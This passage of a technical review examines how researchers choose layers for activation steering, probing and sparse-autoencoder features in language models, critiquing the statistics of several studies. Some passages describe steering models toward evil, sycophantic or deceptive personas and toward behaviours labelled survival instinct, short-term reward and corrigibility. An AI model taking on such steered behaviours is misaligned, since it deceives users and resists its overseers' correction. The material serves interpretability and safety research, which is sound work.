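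Heyman and Vandeputte found that later layers can also make a crude change more natural. They compared steered activations with the activations a model has when an instruction asks for the same behaviour. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding a vector at one layer initially moved the activations further from the prompted ones. Several layers later, the steered activations were closer to the prompted ones than unsteered activations were, so the later layers had reshaped the change without removing it.

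How much of a change survives can also guide the choice of vector. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, look for directions whose effects grow as they pass from a source layer $s$ to a later target layer $t$. The Jacobian $J$ describes how a small change at $s$ alters the activations at $t$, and the method looks for

$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \|J_{s \to t}\,v\|$$

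Finding strong steering directions takes about 15 passes through the model for each pair of layers, few enough to map every pair in Qwen3-14B. On seven tests of risky behaviour, the resulting vectors steered that model more strongly than contrastive activation addition (CAA) did. The calculation doesn't identify the behaviour each direction produces, so researchers still have to check that.

### How a prompt spreads its effect over the layers

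A written instruction also changes a model's activations, and it does so at many layers. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas in three models. They had each model write a reply under an instruction such as one to flatter the user. They then ran the same reply through the model without the instruction and subtracted:

$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{with instruction}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}}$$

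The length of $\Delta_\ell$ gives the total effect built up by layer $\ell$. To find a single layer's contribution, they kept the effects of all earlier layers but hid the instruction from that layer alone. The resulting difference in the layer's output is the part that comes from reading the instruction there.

Layers that contribute a lot alternate with layers that contribute almost nothing outside the first few tokens of the question. The effect also varies between tokens and is stronger at the ends of sentences and at points where the reply could have gone another way. Ordinary mean-difference steering, by contrast, adds the same vector to every token.

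Past some depth, layers stop making large contributions and the total effect starts to level off. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and persona, the layer used for persona steering was either the last layer with a large contribution or the one right after it. This makes sense if a single steering vector works best where the instruction would already have had most of its effect.

Matching in 8 of 9 combinations of model and persona is less impressive than it sounds. Chen and colleagues had not tested Llama-3.2-3B, so Heyman and Vandeputte chose its layer, 16, themselves for all three personas. The layer was chosen independently in the other six combinations, and at least five of those match. But those six come from only two models, and within each model the pattern is nearly the same for every persona. A match is also easier to get because either of two neighbouring layers counts. A better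 test would be to predict the layer in several new models before anyone ran a sweep.

### Steering several layers together

If prompting works across many layers, steering several at once may imitate it better. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha_\ell v_\ell \quad \text{for each layer } \ell \text{ in a chosen set } S$$

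so that each layer has its own vector and its own strength. Many studies use a block of neighbouring layers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, steers layers 11 to 13 in Qwen3.5-4B and layers 22 to 25 in Qwen2.5-32B.

Bajwa and Poesio chose their blocks by causal effect. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a conversation in which the assistant was honest and asked whether it had been deceptive. They then recorded $D = P(\text{yes}) - P(\text{no})$. The normalised indirect effect of steering is

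$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{steered honest}} - D_{\text{honest}}}{D_{\text{deceptive}} - D_{\text{honest}}}$$

If $D$ is −0.6 for honest conversations, 0.2 for deceptive ones and −0.2 for honest ones under steering, the effect is 0.5, meaning that steering moved the model's judgement halfway from the honest value to the deceptive one.

The researchers measured the effect of steering at each layer separately and chose the five neighbouring layers with the highest total. The effect was spread over neighbouring layers, which supports steering a block of them. But adding up single-layer effects doesn't test steering all five at once. At each layer, a strength of 1 moves the average honest activation to the average deceptive one. Doing this at all five layers could overshoot by a wide margin, because each layer passes on most of the changes made at earlier layers. This may be partly why the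 text became incoherent at higher strengths.

Steering at the chosen blocks also changed the model's judgements more reliably than its written replies. With high-stakes conversations unlike the training data, a strength of 2 had an effect of 1.34 on the model's judgement, but its replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a 10-point scale of the behaviour. But with sycophancy on maths questions, a strength of 1 moved the model's judgement the wrong way (−0.92), while its replies rose from about 1 to 9.42. A sweep scored on written replies might well have picked different blocks.

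Heyman and Vandeputte's results give the best evidence for using many layers. They trained vectors to imitate the effect of an instruction, either at one layer or at all of them. The table gives the strength of the persona out of 100 when the text has a coherence of 80 out of 100:

| Steering | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, mean difference | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
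| One layer, trained vector | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| All layers, trained vectors | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |

Steering all layers instead of using one trained vector adds 10 to 25 points, or 35 to 41 points when the text has to be as coherent as a prompted reply. It also removes the need to choose a layer, although it requires training.

How the vector is made also matters. In both Llama models, replacing the mean-difference vector with a trained one at the same layer adds more than 30 points, but in Qwen it makes the result slightly worse.

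### What can distort a sweep

The most basic problem is that a vector of fixed length changes long activations less than short ones. An example with invented numbers shows how this can create a false peak. Suppose that three layers are equally good for steering. At each of them, adding a vector 10 to 40 percent as long as the activation changes the behaviour. Anything shorter does nothing and anything longer garbles the text. A researcher adds a vector of length 10 at each layer:

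| Invented example | Layer 5 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| Added vector, as a share of it | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| Result | Garbled text | Behaviour changes | No effect |

The sweep shows a clear peak in the middle, even though the layers are equally good. Adding vectors of length 2, 10 and 50 would make the added vector 20 percent of the average activation length at every layer, and the peak would disappear. Researchers should leave the first token out of that average, because its very long vector would distort it.

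The raw mean-difference vector avoids part of the problem because it tends to be longer where activations are longer, but the same multiplier can then add very different amounts. Li and Kasneci trained with multipliers of ±0.5 in two models but ±0.25 in Qwen2.5-14B, because its activations were larger at the chosen layer. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* uses a multiplier of 3 for every model in its main comparison.

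One steering strength may not suit all models, even with careful scaling. In Xu's tests, the Gemma models did best at a strength of 1 and collapsed at 1.5, while the Qwen models were still improving at 2, the highest strength tested. Trying several strengths at every layer is safer, but testing five strengths instead of one requires generating five times as many answers.

The best layer also depends on how the effect is scored. Suppose that adding a vector at one layer raises a behaviour by 3 points and subtracting it lowers the behaviour by 0.2, while another layer gives 1.4 points each way. The first layer has the larger total effect, but the second is more useful to someone who wants control in both directions. Li and Kasneci say in one appendix that they chose the layer with the strongest effect and in another that they chose the most balanced one. They attribute the balanced rule to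 Panickssery and colleagues, but Bajwa and Poesio say that Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer with the largest effect.

In Xu's work, the scoring method and the range of layers tested affected which layer came out best. A smaller test on the tuned Gemma-2-9B covered only layers 28 to 41 and counted words such as "imagine" and "like". Layer 29 came first with three such words, compared with two at layers 28, 30 and 31. In the full sweep, which scored the quality of the answers, the best layer was 18, outside the smaller test's range.

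Xu chose the layer on one set of prompts and reported results on another, so luck in choosing the layer doesn't inflate the gains. But Xu tried five steering strengths on the 300 test prompts and reported the best one, so the reported gains are probably a little too high.

Chance also affects which layer scores highest. Xu's scores have a standard error of at most 0.06 on 300 prompts, which would be about 0.10 on the 100 used for the sweep. If all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would still be about 0.2 points above the average. The real figure is smaller because every layer is tested on the same prompts, but a lead of a few hundredths of a point is no reason to prefer layer 18 to layer 17.

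## Whether the layer that reads a concept best also steers it best

Probing every layer takes far less computation than a steering sweep, so many researchers steer where a probe reads the concept best. This works only if that layer is also a good place to change the concept. Bigelow and colleagues, for example, chose layer 9 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because their probes did nearly as well there as at any other layer, but steering at that layer alone had no effect.

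### Locating a fact and editing it

An early warning came from research on facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the best layer for changing a fact is the one that holds it. They located 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, using a method called causal tracing. In one example, a model completes a sentence about the city of the Space Needle with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Causal tracing then copies the feed-forward outputs of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run into the noisy one and measures how much of the probability returns:

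$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If the probability rises to 0.462, the effect is 0.5, and those layers carry about half of what the model needs to give the answer.

Next, they replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, which edits a single feed-forward weight matrix at a chosen layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

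These percentages make tracing look somewhat worse than it is. ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that one layer, leaving little for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods, where tracing explained at most 3.2 percent more of the variation. Tracing was most informative when the editing task used the same conditions as tracing, with a noisy subject and the true answer as the goal.

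Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several others have added to the residual stream. A fact may therefore be stored in a few layers even though an edit at any of many layers could change it. Unlike causal tracing, probing doesn't measure an effect on the model's output, so it gives even weaker evidence about the best place to intervene.

### Reading and steering emotions in three models

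Wang and colleagues tested the assumption for steering, using three models that accept text, audio and images: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5. For each kind of input, they collected 25 examples of each of five emotions, 375 in total.

To measure how well each layer reads emotions, they averaged its token vectors and rescaled them so that a few dominant directions couldn't hide the emotions. They trained one linear probe on audio and another on images, then tested both on text. A layer's reading score is the average of the two accuracies.

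To measure steering, they took the average difference between emotional and neutral examples at each layer and removed its two most dominant directions. They added the result while the model answered neutral prompts, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that each answer expressed the target emotion. The steering effect is the rise in that probability. For comparison, they also added random vectors of the same length. The sweep of Qwen's 28 layers covered three emotions, two strengths, five random seeds and 20 prompts, for a total of 16,800 answers.

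The numbers in brackets are relative depths, with layers counted from 0:

| Model | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Distance | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 9 | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reading and steering happen in different layers. They say the steering band, from 0.48 to 0.74, is the same in every architecture, and recommend using it instead of probe accuracy to choose a layer.

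They had decided in advance to count a model as showing a separation if its correlation was below 0.30 or its peaks were at least five layers apart. In all three models, the correlation was not below 0.30, but the peaks were at least five layers apart. The distance criterion is easy to meet by chance, though. If each peak were equally likely to fall on any layer, the two would be at least five layers apart about 70 percent of the time in a 28-layer model and 77 percent in a 36-layer one. The correlations are positive in every model, so layers that read emotions better also tend to steer them better.

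The evidence for a shared steering band is weak as well. Three depths chosen at random would all lie within a band this narrow about 17 percent of the time. MiniCPM also hardly responded to steering. Adding the joy vector at four layers raised its joy score by only 0.022, with a 95 percent interval from −0.064 to 0.122, so its peak at layer 19 may be noise. Without MiniCPM, the only evidence for the band is two models whose best layers are at opposite ends of it.

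The best layer for steering also depends on which tokens receive the vector. *Line of Sight* (2025) steers a vision-language model by adding vectors only at the image tokens, and finds that earlier layers work better. Erasing the image tokens after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of the text, because the model had already copied the necessary information to other tokens. A vector added to the image tokens at layer 20 would therefore come too late to have much effect, even if layer 20 were ideal for steering at the text tokens.

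### What the 26-fold gap compares

The most striking number in the study is a 26-fold difference in steering effect between the recommended band and the best layer for reading. It comes from a test on Qwen with 30 prompts:

| Where the joy vector is added | Rise in joy | 95% interval | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| Layer 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
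| Layer 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

The 26-fold figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Moving a single vector from layer 27 to layer 18 increases the effect about sevenfold, and using four layers instead of one increases it another 3.6 times. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the sevenfold figure but say that location accounts for most of the total gap. The sevenfold ratio is itself very uncertain, because the intervals for the two layers overlap and both include zero. The larger sweep gave a similar effect at layer 18 (+0.194), so steering there probably works, but these data don't establish how many times better it is than steering at layer 27.

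Layer 27 is also an unusually bad place to steer because it is Qwen's last layer, and no later layers can act on the vector. Choosing a layer with a probe but excluding the last few layers would avoid this problem.

Most of the evidence concerns joy. In the sweep, steering at the best single layer raised anger by only 0.079 and sadness by 0.040. When GPT-5.5 rated 150 answers steered at four layers, joy rose by 0.246, and anger and sadness by about 0.02 each.

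The reading test also differs from normal practice. People who choose a layer with a probe usually train and test it on the same kind of text, whereas these probes were trained on audio or images and tested on text. Their accuracy was about 56 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Probes trained and tested on text might be most accurate at a different layer.

### Steerable, readable, committed

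Wang and colleagues explain the separation by the order in which Qwen processes an emotion. In their account, the emotion becomes steerable first and fully readable later, before the model selects a word for it. Steering works best while the representation is stable but the model hasn't yet selected its next token.

They found the point of commitment by applying the logit lens in 90 runs, 30 for each of three emotions. The word for the target emotion ranked around 10,000th in the vocabulary until layer 22, then jumped close to the top at layer 23. Steering peaked at layer 19, and the probe reached 95 percent of its best accuracy, which they count as full readability, at layer 20.

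The order of the first two stages depends on a difference of one layer, but the steering peak isn't known that precisely. Averaged over emotions, steering peaks at layer 18 with the weaker vector and layer 20 with the stronger one. The comparison of the three models uses layer 20, which makes the steerable and readable stages coincide. Using layer 18 instead would contradict another of the study's predictions, that steering should peak within four layers of commitment.

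The 95 percent mark also weakens the case against probes. Picking the first layer with nearly the best reading accuracy, instead of the layer with the best, would have led to layer 20, where steering peaked. Accuracy rises by about 3 more percentage points between there and layer 27. With 125 text examples, a single accuracy score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the reading peak at layer 27 could easily be noise.

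The claim that commitment happens late is better supported, because the word's rank changes abruptly. But the logit lens can miss information that earlier layers store in another form, and a text can sound joyful without using the word "joy". The analysis also covers only Qwen, so it can't show that other models follow the same order.

### A formula for the steering layer

The same idea leads Wang and colleagues to a formula with two factors. Steering at layer $L$ should work if the layer already represents the concept and enough layers remain to act on the change:

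$$\text{steer}(L) \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe}(L) - \theta) \times \max(0,\ L_{\max} - L - \tau)$$

Here $\text{probe}(L)$ is the reading accuracy at layer $L$, $L_{\max}$ is the index of the last layer, $\theta$ is the lowest useful accuracy, and $\tau$ is the number of later layers that must remain. Suppose the last layer is 27, $\theta$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0. If layer 20 has an accuracy of 0.60, it scores 0.10 × 7 = 0.70. If layer 26 has an accuracy of 0.65, it scores 0.15 × 1 = 0.15. The formula therefore chooses layer 20, although layer 26 reads the concept better.

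Wang and colleagues searched for the best $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately in each model:

| Model | $\theta$ | $\tau$ | Predicted layer | Measured layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The researchers adjusted two numbers in each model to match one known peak, so the close matches in Qwen and Phi-4 are not predictions. In Phi-4, setting $\tau$ to 14 makes the formula zero from layer 17 onwards, so layer 16 is the last layer where it can be nonzero. A fair test would fix both values using some models and then predict the peak in a new one.

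MiniCPM's measured steering peak comes nine layers after its reading peak, and no choice of values would let the formula predict that. After the layer with the highest reading accuracy, accuracy is no higher and fewer layers remain, so the formula can never put the steering peak later than the reading peak. Either the formula is missing a factor, as Wang and colleagues think, or the measured peak is noise, since MiniCPM barely responds to steering.

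### When many layers read equally well

Probe accuracy often has no clear peak that would identify a best layer. Sadeghi and Becker, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured reading and steering at ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For reading, they used AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random example with the concept above a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. From three-eighths of the way through the layers onwards, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 for any model and concept.

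Steering varied far more. The table shows truthfulness in Llama and sentiment in Qwen. The steering columns use different units, so their sizes can't be compared with each other:

| Relative depth | Llama, truthfulness: reading | Steering | Qwen, sentiment: reading | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.880 | 0.040 |
| 0.3125 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.943 | 0.364 |
| 0.4375 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.964 | 0.589 |
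| 0.5 | 0.959 | 0.194 | 0.967 | 0.668 |
| 0.5625 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 0.967 | 1.050 |
| 0.75 | 0.939 | 0.041 | 0.957 | 1.266 |
| 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.955 | 1.359 |

In Llama, the steering effect on truthfulness falls by about 98 percent between layers 10 and 28, while the probe's AUROC falls by less than 0.01. In Qwen, the sentiment probe works equally well at layers 16 and 18, but steering is more than 50 percent stronger at layer 18.

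Each layer had its own limit on how much steering could change the model's predictions on unrelated text, so comparisons between layers are approximate. The different limits don't explain the decline in Llama, because steering at layer 28 did almost nothing even though the limit there was about 15 times as high as at layer 4.

Across the three models and two concepts, steering at the layer where the probe has the highest AUROC gives 68 to 94 percent of the effect at the best of the ten layers, and 77 percent on average. Always using the layer halfway through the model gives 75 percent on average, and choosing one of the ten at random gives 49 percent. Choosing a layer with the probe is therefore clearly better than choosing at random, but only slightly better than always steering in the middle. Billa also found trained probes a poor guide and uses the model's own output matrix instead.

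A probe is still useful for ruling out very early layers, but not for choosing between the many later layers where reading is almost equally good. At one-eighth of the depth, reading was worst in all six cases, by a clear margin in five, and steering had little or no effect in any of them.

### Good probes make poor steering vectors

Even at a single layer, the best direction for reading may not be the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions given by

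$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference between examples with and without the concept, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the activations vary within each group. A small $\lambda$ gives less weight to noisy directions, which helps a probe separate the groups. A very large $\lambda$ gives the ordinary mean difference.

Suppose an activation has two entries and the group averages differ by 1 in both. If the variance within each group is 100 for the first entry and 1 for the second, a probe with a very small $\lambda$ gives them weights of about 0.01 and 1. The probe gives the first entry little weight because that entry is noisy, but the model may still use it when writing an answer. Adding the probe direction would then leave out about half of the difference between the groups.

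For truthfulness, the best probe directions had only 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's steering effect at the same level of side effects. For sentiment, they steered about as well. In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness was almost useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60, but it steered better than the best probe. Across all the layers tested, directions closer to the mean difference steered better in 59 of 60 cases. So a researcher who uses probes to choose a layer shouldn't automatically use the probe's weights as the steering vector.

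A probe can even be highly accurate without having learned anything about the input. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests this with function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming an object's colour. Probes ranked the right answer in their top ten at least 82 percent of the time, but there were only about eight colours to choose from, and control probes that couldn't use the task's real structure did just as well. The vectors still steered most of the models. Anyone using probe accuracy to choose a layer therefore needs to compare it with a control first.

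### Speech models give mixed results

Speech recognition is a harder test, because changing a concept inside the model has to improve something else. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, studied three speech-to-text models that make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than others. They trained probes for speakers' sex, age and accent at every layer. Then they steered recordings from a group with more errors towards a group with fewer, and measured the share of words the model got wrong.

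The match between reading and steering varied between models and methods:

| Model and attribute | Steering vector | Rank correlation | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sex | Mean difference | 0.004 | 9 | 23 |
| Whisper, sex | Probe weights | −0.29 | not given | not given |
| HuBERT, age | Mean difference | 0.64 | 13 | 12 |
| HuBERT, age, second dataset | Probe weights | 0.51 | not given | not given |

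A probe would have led almost directly to the best layer for steering age in HuBERT, but it would not have helped at all in finding the best one for steering sex in Whisper. Bourrel and colleagues conclude that probes can narrow the search in some cases but don't provide a general rule.

The lack of correlation in Whisper is weaker evidence than it looks. The error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points, and the steering results that stood out from noise reduced errors by less than 0.25 points. With effects this small, a layer could seem best by chance, especially because the researchers kept the best of several steering strengths at each layer. Even in HuBERT, steering lowered teenagers' error rate of 27.6 percent by only 0.44 points.

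Steering can also change a probe's classifications without improving the model's output. In Wav2Vec2, the third model, one vector raised the share of male speakers that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8 percent to almost 100 percent, but the transcription error rate rose slightly. Most of the change faded in later layers, and there was no strong reason to expect a more female-sounding representation to reduce transcription errors.

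### Where reading does help

The best evidence that probe accuracy helps identify where to steer comes from work on attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each attention step. Inference-time intervention (ITI), an early steering method, adds vectors to the heads where linear probes best separate true answers from false ones. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated the method on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. Steering the 16 heads with the highest probe accuracy made answers more truthful and informative than steering 16 random heads typically did (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

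The advantage of heads chosen by probes disappeared when they used better vectors. They trained the changes at each set of heads to favour true answers over false ones, instead of taking mean differences. Random heads then worked about as well as those chosen by probes, and both came close to training every head. They also tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five were each as effective as training the full set, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

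This suggests that probe accuracy mainly predicts the quality of a mean-difference vector. The probe and the vector come from the same activations, so if true and false answers hardly differ at a head, its mean difference will be mostly noise. Training can still find a useful vector at such a head. Probe accuracy may therefore help in choosing heads for mean-difference steering without showing where the model stores truthfulness.

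A more flexible probe might be a better guide. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, argue that linear probes miss information that heads store in tangled, nonlinear forms. For each head, their method trains a small network to compress an activation into eight codes, drawn from a set of 32, while keeping examples with the same label close together. Two more small networks learn which code sequences are typical of true answers and which of false ones. An example $x$ then gets the score

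$$r(x) = \log p_{+}(x) - \log p_{-}(x)$$

where $p_{+}$ and $p_{-}$ are the probabilities that these two networks give to its codes. A head ranks highly if the scores separate true and false answers well on held-out examples. REAL steers the top 48 heads with mean-difference vectors, making them stronger at higher-ranked heads.

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Zhan and colleagues report that REAL achieved an average relative improvement of 20 percent over ITI and a maximum of 81.5 percent. The maximum comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where ITI did much worse than no steering. Its multiple-choice accuracy was 40.2 percent unsteered, 24.5 percent with ITI and 44.4 percent with REAL, so REAL gained only 4.2 points over no steering. Across the five Llama models in the comparison, REAL's relative gains over ITI average about 15 percent.

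The choice of heads seems to matter more than adjusting their strengths. In Llama2-7B-Chat, steering REAL's 48 heads at equal strength gave 36.9 percent accuracy and adjusting the strengths gave 37.0 percent, compared with 32.8 percent for ITI. But Zhan and colleagues didn't compare their heads with random ones, which is an important test given Wang and Veitch's results.

They also used their scores to rank whole layers in the same model. The table gives the change in the probability of the matching answer between steering against a behaviour and steering towards it:

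| Behaviour | Five highest-ranked layers | Five lowest-ranked layers |
|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | +0.296 | +0.135 |
| Short-term reward | +0.067 | +0.015 |
| Hallucination | +0.060 | −0.017 |
| Corrigibility | +0.028 | +0.007 |

The highest-ranked layers did better than the lowest-ranked ones for every behaviour, so the ranking can separate good layers from bad ones. But each result uses only about 50 questions, and most of the differences are small. The lowest-ranked layers are also easy to beat if they are near the ends of the model, where steering often fails. Comparing the top five layers with five neighbouring middle layers, the usual default, would show whether training a separate network for every head is an improvement.

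## Which layer to take features from when explaining a model

A badly chosen layer is harder to notice when explaining a model than when steering it. A bad steering layer is usually easy to spot because the vector has no effect or the output is nonsense. But a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of features at any layer, and that list doesn't show what the model computes ten layers later.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines an SAE as an encoder and a decoder for one component of a model at one layer. For the residual stream at layer $\ell$, they are

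$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ holds the feature strengths, $\sigma$ keeps only a few of them above zero, and $\hat h_\ell$ is the rebuilt activation. A common size for Gemma-2-2B is 16,384 features per layer.

A feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines which inputs activate it, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. People usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, which involves only the encoder row, while steering with the feature mainly uses the decoder column.

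### From single words to wider context

Some of the simplest features respond to a single word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched for them among 3.9 million features from six models. In GPT-2 small, they found 364, 91 percent of them in the first layer. They report the 364 as 1.48 percent of features, but they divided the count from all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer. The share across all layers is 0.12 percent. In the Gemma models, such features are spread over the first five layers.

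Features also change fastest in the first few layers. About 87 percent of the first-layer features in GPT-2 small, and 83 percent in Gemma-2-2B, have no close match in the second layer. In Gemma, the share falls to 52 percent between the second and third layers, and below 5 percent in later layers. The threshold for a close match is a cosine similarity of only 0.3, so features can still change a lot over ten or twenty layers.

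Deeper features draw on more of the text. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measure how strongly a feature's strength $z_a$ responds to a small change in the embedding $x_t$ of each earlier token. They turn these responses into shares $p_t$ and compute their entropy:

$$p_t = \frac{\|\partial z_a/\partial x_t\|^2}{\sum_{s}\|\partial z_a/\partial x_s\|^2}, \qquad H_a = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

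A feature that depends on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that depends equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In Gemma-2-2B, the average entropy rises with depth and levels off at around layers 13 to 16 of 26. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in other Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 9 billion parameters.

By this measure, an SAE at layer 22 wouldn't give more abstract features than one at layer 15. But the entropy of the whole residual stream follows roughly the same curve, so the rise comes mostly from the layers, not from the SAE features in particular. A feature can also draw on the whole text without being abstract, as one that counted commas would.

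Features with higher entropy were harder to trigger by inserting telltale words (a correlation of −0.46), as we would expect of abstract features. But they also seem to have missed paraphrases slightly more often (a correlation of 0.27), whereas we would expect abstract features to miss them less often.

### Features that detect and features that act

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two parts of a feature separately. They took 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens whose logits each feature's direction raises most. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear on this list.

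For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked token from the list. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, the score is the change in

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

In the first half of both models, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. In between, both scores are low.

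One feature at layer 8 of Gemma activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Steering with it had no effect at low strength, but at high strength the model repeated "school" as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

Features in the middle layers may have large effects despite their low scores, because both scores depend on a list of tokens, and a concept such as "the speaker is being sarcastic" has no such list. The rise in output scores near the end is partly a result of how the score is computed. The logit lens uses the output matrix to make the list, and little else remains after the last layers.

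Arad and colleagues then steered with the features and counted how often the listed tokens appeared. Using features from all layers gave about 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens per text, and using only later layers gave about 0.8. Requiring a high output score as well raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, so selecting features by output score helped more than selecting them by depth.

Counting listed tokens favours features that simply promote those tokens. AxBench, a steering benchmark, is a more independent test. Another model rates each text from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and the score is the harmonic mean. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

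| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Layer 31 works better with no filter or a weak one, but layer 20 works better with the strictest filter. One possible reason is that layer 20 has fewer features that affect the output, though those features make it easier for the model to write sensible text around the concept.

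Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from filtering, measured against the original AxBench result. The strictest filter multiplies their own unfiltered score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. That filter also leaves fewer features, and so presumably fewer concepts, while the other methods' scores cover the full set.

### Deleting a feature

High output scores show that a feature can change the output when someone amplifies it. Whether the model relies on the feature in normal use is another matter, and Cho and colleagues tested this by deleting features one at a time. If a feature has strength $z_i$ and direction $w_i$, the edited activation is

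$$h' = h - z_i w_i$$

For this test, they chose features whose direction is much closer to one word's embedding than to any other's. They ran 4,096 passages of 128 tokens through each model and recorded how deleting the feature changed that word's logit wherever the feature was active. As controls, they deleted random features from the same SAE with similar average strength.

The tests covered 208 layers in seven combinations of model and SAE family. In 178 of them, deleting the word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than deleting the controls did. The effect grew with depth:

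| Model and SAE family | Significant layers | Logit change, first quarter of layers | Logit change, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.010 | −0.043 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.070 | −0.229 |

"Causally necessary" is a strong term for effects this small. A drop of 0.262 multiplies the odds of the word by 0.77, and a drop of 0.006 multiplies them by 0.994. Cho and colleagues report that the effects grow with depth by a factor of 13 to 30, but this holds only for Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma-3-1B, they grow by a factor of three to four.

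Some of the growth also follows from how the features were selected. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed words and to score the next word, so a direction close to a word's embedding also raises that word's logit, and removing it just before the output lowers the logit almost by definition. Cho and colleagues partly addressed this with controls that were equally close to an embedding, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests. Their selection may still mix early features that detect a word with late features that predict it.

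Deleting features from early layers did 4 to 16 times as much total damage to the layers that followed as deleting them from late layers. But early layers have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has, on average, seven to nine times as many later layers as one in the last quarter. The totals alone therefore don't show that early features affect each later layer more strongly.

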